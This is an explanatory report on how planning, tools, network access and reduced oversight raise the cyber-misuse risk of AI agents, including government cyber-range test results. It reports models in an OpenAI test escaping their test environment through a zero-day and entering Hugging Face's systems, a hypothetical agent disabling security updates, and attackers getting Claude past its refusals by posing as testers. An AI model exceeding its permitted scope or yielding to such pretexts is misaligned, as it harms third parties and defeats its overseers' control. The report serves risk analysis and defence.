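# How planning, tool use, network access and reduced oversight change the misuse risk of AI agents

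## AI agents, cyber attacks and nuclear command explained

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result as text, and chooses again until it meets a goal or somebody stops it. An agent can operate the software needed to break into a computer network, whereas the same model in a chatbot can only describe how to do so. Criminals and state-backed groups have already used agents in real intrusions. Armed forces are adopting agents too, so the security concerns now range from ordinary computer crime to the systems that control nuclear weapons.

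"AI agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and compares two leading companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on the model directing its own steps and tool use. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further by including "little to no human oversight" in its definition. That wording is awkward for studying the effects of oversight, because a system would stop being an agent as soon as a person checked its work. It is simpler to treat oversight as something that varies between agents.

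*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues thirty commercial products that met its practical test for an agent. Each needed some autonomy, the ability to pursue a broad goal through smaller ones, the ability to change things outside the conversation, and enough flexibility to handle vague instructions. In practice, a product had to make at least three tool calls reliably without step-by-step direction and have write access to a computer. The Index uses words like "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computation, without implying intention. The same applies to "plan" and "decide" wherever the subject is software.

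### From chatbot to agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or send an email by itself. Developers give it those abilities by connecting it to ordinary software, which engineers call scaffolding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word for both the tools and the code that links them to the model.

A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a web browser, a command line or a program that scans a network. The scaffolding lists the available tools in the text that the model reads. When the model outputs a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and the details it needs, the scaffolding runs that tool, adds the result to the text and runs the model again.

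A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so scaffolding includes some form of memory for long jobs. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design with a short-term memory for the current job and a searchable long-term memory for everything older.

The last component is permissions, meaning the accounts, passwords and access rights an owner gives the agent. An agent with a file editor can change only the files its account may open. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, directly links an agent's privileges to the level of risk it can introduce.

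According to *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), an agent's skill at planning depends on the model and its memory, the actions it can take depend on its tools, and its autonomy depends only on how somebody has configured the system. A better model can therefore make an agent plan better with the same tools, and a new tool can let the same model do something it could not do before. An owner who switches off requests for permission gives the agent more autonomy without changing the model's skill.

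Stein divided 177,436 publicly available tools into those that only read or analyse data and "action" tools, which change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending a payment. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, though Stein could not observe whether anyone ran the tools they downloaded. Most of the activity is mundane, with software development accounting for about 90% of downloads.

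### One task, done twice

Suppose a small museum wants to change the winter opening hours on its website.

With a chatbot, an employee pastes in the old text and asks for a new version. The chatbot returns a paragraph, perhaps with the web code already in place. The employee does everything else: finds the right file, logs in to the server, swaps the text, notices that the footer still shows the old hours, and fixes that too. The employee also runs the loop, copying the error message back into the chat and asking again if the page breaks.

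With an agent, the employee types one sentence asking it to put the new hours everywhere on the site. The agent plans by breaking the goal into steps (find each page that mentions the hours, edit it, preview the site, publish) and tracking which steps are complete. If the preview still shows the old hours on one page because that page draws them from a separate calendar file, the agent edits the calendar instead. Changing course after a failure like this is also part of planning.

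The agent first uses tools when it searches for files, and it keeps using them during the editing and the preview. It could do all of this on a laptop with no network connection.

The agent needs network access when it publishes, because it has to reach the museum's web server and log in there. A connection to that server alone lets it do this job and little else. If it can reach the open internet, it can look up how the calendar software works, but it will also read pages written by strangers. Some of those pages may contain text meant to make the model treat it as an instruction, a trick that security specialists call prompt injection.

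Human oversight depends on the employee's role, even when the model, tools and connection stay the same. The employee is in the loop if the scaffolding waits for their approval before publication, on the loop if they watch the agent's actions and can stop it, and out of the loop if they leave it running unattended.

In practice, a single job often mixes these levels of oversight. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions that are hard to reverse or where a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting critical records. They want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They also warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, so a person who is formally on the loop may see little of what an agent does in time to intervene.

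Researchers also use finer scales, whose levels do not correspond to one another. Staufer and colleagues draw on one that describes the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Lazer and colleagues use five levels that describe the system, from a single reply to a single request at level 0 to continuous planning, acting and learning at level 4. A high level on the second scale gives some indication of what the software can do, but little of whether anyone is watching it.

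### What a cyber attack involves

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the general sequence that intrusions tend to follow. Attackers choose a target and learn about it, look for a weakness, prepare a way to exploit it, and break in. They then keep their access long enough to reach their objective, such as stealing data or destroying systems.

In an end-to-end attack, one system carries out every stage, from finding the target to reaching the objective. If an agent finds a weakness and a person works out how to exploit it, the attack is not end-to-end. Most published tests measure separate skills, so a high score on one doesn't show whether the same system could link the stages.

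A cyber range comes closer to testing the whole sequence. It is a simulated computer network where people or agents can practise attack and defence without harming anyone. Its designers choose the network's size, how secure it is, and whether anyone defends it during the test, so results from two ranges can mean quite different things.

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not know about, so no fix exists yet. The name refers to the zero days the maker has had to repair it. Once the maker knows about a flaw, a fix is often available, and the owner's safety depends largely on having installed it. Against a zero-day, the owner has to rely on other protections, such as limits on what an intruder can reach and monitoring that detects odd behaviour.

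### What nuclear command systems do

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, sensors, computers and communications links that a state uses to warn its leaders of an attack and direct its nuclear forces. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the American system, which has more than 250 components. Other nuclear-armed states have their own systems.

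To warn of an attack, satellites detect the heat of a missile launch within minutes, and ground radars then track the missile in flight. Command centres assess the sensor data and connect the president with advisers and military commanders. If the president orders the use of nuclear weapons, a command centre sends the order as an Emergency Action Message to missile silos, bombers and submarines. Phone lines, undersea cables, radio, satellites and specially equipped aircraft carry messages in both directions, because leaders need to hear from the forces as well as instruct them.

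The Pentagon divides nuclear command into five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. Force direction covers stopping and disabling weapons as well as launching them, and force management includes routine crew training and equipment maintenance. Cortino and Murphy point out that these functions would blur together in a crisis. An intercontinental missile can arrive in under half an hour, which would leave little time to keep them separate.

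Much of this resembles any military command system, which also gathers information and passes orders. One difference is that in the United States only the president can authorise a nuclear launch, whereas commanders in conventional operations routinely delegate the authority to use force to officers far below them.

NC3 also has to meet what specialists call the "always/never" requirement. A valid presidential order must always get through, and a weapon must never launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authorisation. These requirements conflict, because an extra check against unauthorised use could also delay an authorised order. The system also has to keep working during a nuclear attack, including the electromagnetic pulse from a detonation, which can disable electronics over a wide area, so it has airborne command posts and several separate ways of sending the same message.

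Decision-support software gathers information, predicts outcomes or proposes options for a human decision-maker, and it can assist at many points without controlling a weapon. Its use complicates the phrase "human in the loop", which has two meanings. In debates about weapons, it means that a person decides to use lethal force and bears responsibility for it. In software engineering, it usually means that a person approves an agent's next important action. A president could make the decision to use force, and bear responsibility for it, while relying on an assessment that an agent had put together without anyone approving its actions.

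### Misuse and unintended action

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. An unintended action is a harmful action that an agent takes without anyone asking for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies misuse as malicious use and unintended actions as malfunctions.

Two hypothetical cases from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners show the difference between misuse and unintended behavior. In the first, a company has an agent that installs software updates, and a malicious insider adds a request to delete security logs to an ordinary instruction. The agent carries out both because its permissions allow it. This is misuse, even though the insider doesn't own the agent. In the second, an owner tells an agent to keep a server running as much as possible, and the agent switches off security updates because they require restarts. This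 isn't misuse, because nobody wanted the updates switched off.

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test from that year in which OpenAI gave several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, a benchmark of hacking skill. To get the answers, the models broke out of the test environment, partly through a zero-day in software that OpenAI ran internally, and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity. It had asked the models to hack only inside the test, so the intrusion at Hugging Face counts as an unintended action, but the same skill would be just as useful to someone who wanted to break in.

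### Capability and risk

The risk from an AI system depends on what it can do, who has access to it, what they intend, and how well the target defends itself. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, one AI system working alone found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. The same list of flaws could help a defender make repairs or an attacker look for ways in, so the percentage measures the system's capability but not the overall risk.

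Model providers have the most influence over access. Their safeguards include training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, checking accounts and restricting the most capable systems to approved customers. These measures are far less effective for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

A model's hacking capability is hard to measure, and test scores can be too high or too low. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a score can be too high if the model's training data included the test questions, or if the test supplies source code that a real attacker would not have. Scores can also be too low, as outsiders have reportedly got stronger hacking performance from some models than pre-release tests found, by building better scaffolding around them. Counting real attacks does not resolve the uncertainty,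 because a rise in reported incidents may come from attackers using AI, defenders getting better at detecting intrusions, or something else.

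## Two views of what agents change in cyber attacks

Hardly anyone disputes that agents make attackers faster, but people disagree about how this changes the risk. Some researchers and officials think it changes the kind of risk. They argue that the supply of skilled labour used to limit how many attacks anyone could mount, but attackers can now buy that labour as computing time, copy it and run it day and night (the scarce-labour argument). Others think agents mostly carry out familiar attacks more quickly, and that familiar defences still stop them (the known-attacks argument).

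### The scarce-labour argument

Breaking into a well-run network takes skilled people a long time. They must study the target, adapt their tools to its mix of software, and keep their access for weeks or months without anyone noticing. RAND, an American research organisation, ranks cyber operations by the resources behind them. On its scale, a large criminal operation takes up to ten people and $1 million, and a leading state's top-priority operation takes up to a thousand people and $1 billion.

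An essay in Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, states most plainly the premise that the number of skilled operators who can plan, run and adapt a campaign in real time often limits what attackers can do. Its example is Russia's war in Ukraine, which Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, has analysed. Russia opened the invasion with an unusually large burst of destructive malware, but it had no large standing force of hackers to sustain that pace through a long war. The shortage of hackers explains only part of what happened, though. Ukraine defended itself well and had foreign help, and Russian missiles and drones did far more damage than Russian hackers, so a bigger force of hackers might not have changed much.

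An attacker with a working agent can run as many copies of it as the available computers allow, which is impossible with a trained human hacker. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue in *When AI Agents Attack* that this "changes the structure of the threat environment". They write that attackers can hand decisions over to software, and that a single operator can run hundreds or thousands of agents against different targets at once. They give the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and had more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days. About 17,000 people ran those accounts, or nearly ninety agents each. None of the agents had to break into anything, so the figure shows how many agents one person can run, but not how many competent hacking agents one person can direct.

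Csernatoni and Pawlak also note that attackers can now target the behaviour of AI systems, for example through prompt injection, as well as flaws in ordinary software. This change has little to do with labour. Of the changes they list, it is the most plausibly new in kind, but it concerns agents as targets of attacks.

The scarce-labour argument matters most for targets that attackers have so far left alone. A gang with ten experts has to choose its victims, and a town council or a small water company may never be worth a month of their time. Such targets might become worth attacking if computing time replaced most of that month. The argument also applies to intelligence services. A service can hold only so many hidden footholds in foreign networks while each one needs a skilled person to look after it. It hesitates to use a foothold for sabotage, because an attack that the victim notices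 usually reveals the foothold. If footholds needed less skilled labour, the service could hold more of them and risk losing some.

More labour does not remove every obstacle. An agent cannot carry a memory stick into a building whose network has no outside connection. Many factories have mechanical safety devices, such as pressure relief valves, that no software can override. A state that threatens a rival with a secret foothold reveals that the foothold exists, and the rival will then look for it and close it. Careful proponents of the scarce-labour argument accept these limits and expect agents to help more with espionage and disruption than with coercion.

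Computing time has its own bottlenecks. Csernatoni and Pawlak point out that an attacker who depends on agents also depends on model providers, cloud companies, hosting and payment services, any of which can cut the attacker off. They also note that the best-documented campaign so far involved a highly capable attacker, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state and that used Claude for most of the work in 2025. The campaign showed a small team getting much more done, but not that anyone can now do the same.

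The most recent official support came on December 1, 2026, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The post responded to a test in which two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, one of them at a median cost of $168. The NCSC told organisations that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely out of date. It also called it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of the NCSC's basic standards. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the post at some length.

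It also expects open-weight models to reach comparable skill during 2027. That date may matter more to the scarce-labour argument than the test result, because nobody can cut off an attacker's access to a downloaded model the way a provider can by closing an account. Still, the NCSC warned against concluding from the test that AI attacks would now succeed against every well-defended organisation.

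### The known-attacks argument

The NCSC has also supplied some of the best current evidence for the other view. One week before the "step change" post, it described the agent-driven incidents that British organisations were reporting and concluded that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had paired software frameworks that specialists designed for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The frameworks worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people without such tools, and they cost little to run. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, and the agency thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

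That is strong evidence about the attacks defenders know of. But an agency hears about intrusions that somebody noticed, so its sample probably overrepresents attacks that are easy to detect. The NCSC itself warned that the advantage may not last if developers start designing these frameworks to avoid detection.

Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations that went wrong. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most of those cases the models got in through basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. This fits the NCSC's 2025 forecast, quoted in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, that up to 2027 AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors".

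Installing a missing server update blocks intruders who rely on the flaw it fixes, whether they are people or agents, so the owner does not need to know which is attacking. But the NCSC now asks organisations to patch their internet-facing systems within hours, where it might once have accepted days, and many will struggle to do that.

The known-attacks argument is weaker for zero-days, because there is no update to install. Csernatoni and Pawlak note that in April 2026 Anthropic declined to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Someone who accepts the known-attacks argument could reply that a zero-day is usually a new example of an old kind of programming mistake, and that the owner's other protections still work. That seems right, but the owner still can't rely on the easiest defence,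 which is installing updates.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the argument a broader basis in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people and organisations mostly in control, and they think this outlook leads to different conclusions about how to reduce misuse. They argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests is not enough, because the harm often depends on circumstances the model has no information about. For example, someone who asks for a persuasive email may want to sell shoes or steal passwords. They would put the main defences where attacks arrive, and they expect many of those defences to resemble existing ones.

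Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse does not assume that criminals will adopt AI as slowly as hospitals and banks. Their follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, separates this argument from their case for slow change in the labour market and bases it on resilience, meaning defences spread across the whole of society. They call the alternative of keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands brittle, because it "relies on a single chokepoint". But they warn that governments that do not invest heavily in resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and work less well. How reassuring the known-attacks argument is therefore depends partly on whether governments are making that investment.

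Defenders also get the tools. A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if both sides can find flaws equally well, the advantage moves to whatever people still do better than AI, such as niche skills, operations against physical equipment, or recruiting insiders. The NCSC's annual report predicts that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the systems, can install monitoring and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. It cautions that this advantage "is not a given" and takes investment to realise. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) describes early results from a British government pilot that used frontier AI on live government systems and found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical.

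### Speed, intensity and control

The remaining support for the known-attacks argument predates AI agents. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argued that a cyber operation can rarely be fast, intense and well controlled at the same time. Speed is how soon the operation takes effect, intensity is how much harm it does, and control is how far the attacker determines what happens and to whom. Increasing one tends to reduce the other two.

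The trade-off arises because an intruder works through someone else's machines, understands them only partly, and fails if the owner discovers the intrusion too early. Working faster leaves less time to learn how the target behaves. A larger effect usually requires interfering with more systems, which raises the chance of being discovered and of affecting something by mistake. Maschmeyer examined five major disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine and found that the trade-off had limited the strategic value of all five.

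Russia released the NotPetya malware against Ukraine in 2017. The malware was quick and very destructive, but it spread around the world and damaged Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. Intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia had the access they needed to the safety controllers but could not predict what the equipment would do. They accidentally set off two shutdowns, which led to their discovery.

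Whether an agent would loosen the trade-off depends on what causes it. If attackers are slow because preparation takes much skilled work, agents can do that work sooner without the attacker giving up any intensity or control. Maschmeyer's trilemma would then partly reflect a shortage of skilled labour. If attackers are slow because they cannot know how an unfamiliar system will react until they interact with it, computing time helps much less. The makers of Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, reportedly had to obtain physical equipment to test it on, and it still spread to computers in other countries. Both explanations are probably true to some degree. The first fits data theft better, since a spy has less need to predict how machinery will behave, and the second fits sabotage.

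### A judgement from February 2026 that has partly dated

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published that February, reached a conclusion close to the known-attacks argument. It found that AI systems were automating more and more steps in a cyber attack but could not yet carry out a whole attack on their own. The systems lost track of what they had already done, issued irrelevant commands and failed to recover from simple errors without help. Its experts knew of no real attack that had run from start to finish without a person, and they could not tell whether AI had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall.

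The statement about ability is now out of date, at least for simulated networks. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite the AI Security Institute's finding that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step intrusion, and the two OpenAI models have since got through a harder network that had no deliberately planted way in. Csernatoni and Pawlak conceded in July that the most advanced systems still struggled with long-term planning and error recovery, but that also looks dated now. However, no security team was defending the network in the December test, and Mythos Preview had struggled against a hardened, actively defended network.

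The statement that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack is about attacks outside the laboratory, so test results cannot disprove it. The intrusion at Hugging Face does not disprove it either, because nobody launched it as an attack.

In late September and again in early November, Martin reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that a matching rise in attacks had yet to appear. On November 24 the NCSC announced a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. This does not show that attacks as a whole have become more common, because the number of AI-assisted attacks would also rise if existing criminals switched to agents and the total stayed the same.

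### What the two arguments share

The NCSC made both arguments within eight days, and they don't contradict each other. One post was about what the best models could do in a test, and the other was about what attackers were doing with cheaper models.

Both sides accept that agents make attacks cheaper and faster. Neither argument depends on attackers having new goals. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes a fundamental change in attackers' goals as unlikely, and greater speed, scale and efficiency as highly likely.

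They also both doubt that model refusals can serve as the main line of defence. In the 2025 campaign, the attackers talked Claude into cooperating by posing as legitimate security testers, and Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude from this that defenders cannot depend on models to regulate themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor reach much the same conclusion, despite their opposite outlook.

Both sides worry about the same victims. Csernatoni and Pawlak name utilities, hospitals, municipalities and small infrastructure operators, which have few technical staff or backups. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that do not. The distinction between a new kind of risk and much more of an old one has little practical meaning for an organisation that has not kept pace. If it lacks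 the basic security that would have stopped an attack, and was previously too unimportant to attack, both arguments are true of it.

The distinction matters more for policy. If attacks were limited mainly by labour, governments have reason to restrict who can use the most capable models and to monitor the supply of computing power. Money should go into fixing old security weaknesses if those are the main problem.

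### Four questions on which they part

Much of the remaining disagreement is about four factual questions. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others.

1. Can agents finish long attacks? The scarce-labour argument needs an agent that can link every stage of an intrusion and recover when one fails. If an expert has to rescue it halfway through, the expert is still the bottleneck. People who make the known-attacks argument can accept success on a simulated network and ask what happens when somebody is defending it.

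2. What do tools and network access add? If most of an agent's hacking ability comes from software that attackers could already download, the model contributes mainly speed and patience. If the combination can do things that neither the model nor the software could do alone, the known-attacks argument loses some of its comfort. Connections also expose an agent to other people's instructions, which could make a company's own agents a way in.

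3. How much human direction do real attacks still need? One person who supervises a thousand agents is a very different threat from one person who supervises three. It also matters what the person does. Choosing a target and collecting the money takes little skill, whereas judging whether a foothold is worth the risk of using it may take years of experience.

4. Who gains? Agents could do most for beginners, who lack the skills, or for experts, who know what to ask for, or for defenders, who can look for their own flaws first. Even the NCSC has more than one answer. Its annual report gives defenders the structural advantage, while Dave Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon also co-wrote the November post on familiar weaknesses, so he evidently thinks that attackers can gain from AI without inventing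 anything.

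## Planning and whether an agent can finish a long attack

At the start of 2026, no model had completed a whole intrusion unaided, even in the AI Security Institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. Models could already do many of the individual tasks involved. But an intruder may need dozens of steps to get from a first foothold to full control of a network, and an agent that gets most of them right can still fail to finish the attack nearly every time.

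### Why long tasks were hard

Suppose an attack has n steps, an agent completes each one with probability p, and it cannot repair a mistake. It must then succeed n times in a row, which has probability pⁿ. In a 32-step attack, an agent with a 90% chance of completing each step will finish about 3% of the time. That rises to 19% if the chance per step is 95%, and to 72% if it is 99%.

Small gains in reliability matter a great deal on long tasks. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% would hardly show in a test of single steps, but it nearly quadruples the chance of finishing a 32-step task. Over 100 steps, it raises the chance from under 1% to 37%. So a new model that finishes a task its predecessors never could may be only slightly more reliable than they were at each step.

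An agent is much more likely to finish if it can notice a failed step and retry it once. If each attempt has a 95% chance of success, both attempts fail on only one step in 400 (0.05 × 0.05), and the chance of finishing all 32 steps rises from 19% to about 92%.

| Chance of completing one step | 32 steps, no retries | 32 steps, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
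| 99% | 72% | over 99% |

But the agent first has to notice the failure. If it notices only half of its failures, the 95% case rises to just 43%. Much of the planning in a long attack consists of recording what has been tried, checking whether it worked, and going back if it didn't. In February, the International AI Safety Report found agents lacking in these skills.

The formula is only a guide because real steps are not independent. If the model cannot do one step at all, retrying won't help, and the agent will never finish even if it is perfect at the other 31. A wrong belief about the network can make several later steps fail. Some mistakes cannot be undone, such as crashing a machine the agent needed. But many networks have more than one route to the same place, so an agent that reaches a dead end may still be able to continue the attack another way.

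The AI Security Institute's data give some evidence that certain steps are especially hard. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps in the 32-step simulation. If each run had ended at its first failure, and failures had been equally likely at every step, that average would imply that about one run in five reached the end. None of its ten runs did. That could be bad luck (the chance is about 9% under these assumptions), but it fits better with a few obstacles that the model could rarely get past. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. The institute cautioned that this kind of progress curve cannot show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for one particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

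### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The AI Security Institute built the 32-step simulation, called "The Last Ones", because its older exercises tested one skill at a time. In those exercises, known as capture-the-flag challenges, a contestant finds and exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of them, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

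The Last Ones is an exercise on a network of about 20 computers in four connected subnetworks. Its designers placed a sequence of weaknesses that leads from initial exploration to control of the whole network, and they estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network, so the exercise does not cover breaking in from outside. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

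In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 runs and completing 22 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second, also finishing in 3 of 10 runs. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's conclusion that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs when the institute tested it in May.

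Ten runs of each version are too few to rule out luck as the cause of that doubling. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also explains that Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal one and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected partners on April 7. Epoch attributes the better range results to the stronger version. If that is right, the improvement doesn't represent a month of progress, because the model behind the May results already existed when the institute published its April ones.

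The institute's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure to complete the range is weak evidence of its skill with industrial systems. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 runs. The Decoder reported that no other model had done so before.

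These attempts are cheap. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro seventy times for the price of one Opus run, but it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the best models when it came out. Repeated runs would add little if they all stopped at the same obstacle.

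A bigger token budget helps the stronger models. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and the AI Security Institute expected it to do better with more tokens. Some of the recorded failures therefore probably stopped too early, and an attacker with more money could let such runs continue.

The institute was cautious in its conclusions because neither range had anyone defending it and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The April results showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable company networks once it was inside, but not whether it could attack well-defended ones. By the summer, the range was also becoming too easy to distinguish between the best models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it on average, according to a chart in The Decoder.

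### Zero Energy

The institute's hardest range, "Zero Energy", simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The designers followed many standard defensive practices, including threat modelling (working out in advance how an intruder might attack and closing off those routes). According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, has no deliberately planted way through.

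In The Last Ones, a solution certainly exists, and an agent that finds one weakness can expect another to follow. Zero Energy has no planned attack route, so an agent may spend hours on an idea that leads nowhere and has to decide when to give up. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says Zero Energy is meant to test whether a model can discover and exploit a path that the range's designers did not put there.

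All the models worked without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come out in July, failed every time, although the institute noted that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, well under half the 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models succeeded in every run, so they can be compared only on speed and cost. The five hours in the headline refer to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

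Twelve successes in twelve runs is much firmer evidence than three in ten runs. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve. The success rate can't be converted into a reliability per step, because a network without a planted route has no fixed number of steps. But an agent that works for 15 hours and succeeds every time is almost certainly recovering from many of its own mistakes.

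GPT-5.6 Sol came close to completing The Last Ones but made no progress on Zero Energy, so the newer range is harder, though the institute could not measure by how much. The Astra models may have succeeded because a modest gain in reliability turns constant failure into constant success, as the arithmetic above shows. Alternatively, Zero Energy may have contained obstacles that only the newer models could get past. The institute's observations support the second explanation more. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its ranges. Both explanations are probably partly true, since original research over many hours also requires recovering from many failed ideas.

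Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve the range until 2027. The institute considers its results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the two models can do. It says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models as "Critical", a level OpenAI reserves for models that can attack hardened targets in new ways with little direction.

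### What the Zero Energy test left out

The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. This was sensible for measuring planning ability, because a refusal halfway through would have ended a run for reasons unrelated to skill. The results therefore apply to the models themselves, not to the products OpenAI sells, which refuse or restrict much of this work.

A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. Although they had no login details, they effectively began as intruders who already had a foothold. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute's next version plans to score attacks that begin from outside separately from those that begin with a foothold. The current perfect scores are much stronger evidence that the models can move through a hardened network and find a way to its most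 sensitive parts than that they can get into one.

The range is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which could make the test easier or harder. A larger network takes longer to explore but has more forgotten machines and careless employees to exploit. The models had no internet access during the test, though an attacker's agent normally would.

The test's most important omission is a security team. Zero Energy had automated controls, but nobody watched the network and responded. A model could make obvious failed attempts and keep trying other approaches for as long as its budget allowed. The test did not measure whether it could avoid detection, keep its access once somebody was looking for it, or do lasting damage.

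### The same model against harder targets

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, worked with OpenAI to examine GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that beat Zero Energy. Irregular used GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison. It concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems at first to contradict the institute's conclusion.

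That judgement draws on a test called FrontierCyber, which uses real, current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found several zero-days in widely used products, which Irregular is disclosing to those responsible for the products. But neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

The two findings are compatible if "hardened" means something different in each. A FrontierCyber challenge requires a specific result against a specific product. An intruder in a network can choose among many products and the connections between them, and needs only one combination that works. Careful design removes many of the working combinations but seldom all. Zero Energy's setup error may also have made more of them available.

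Each layer of protection adds a step to an attack that the agent may be unable to complete. In one of Irregular's examples, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited a flaw in part of a common web browser, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's protective layers for the test. Against a browser with ordinary settings, an attacker would need a second flaw to get through that layer.

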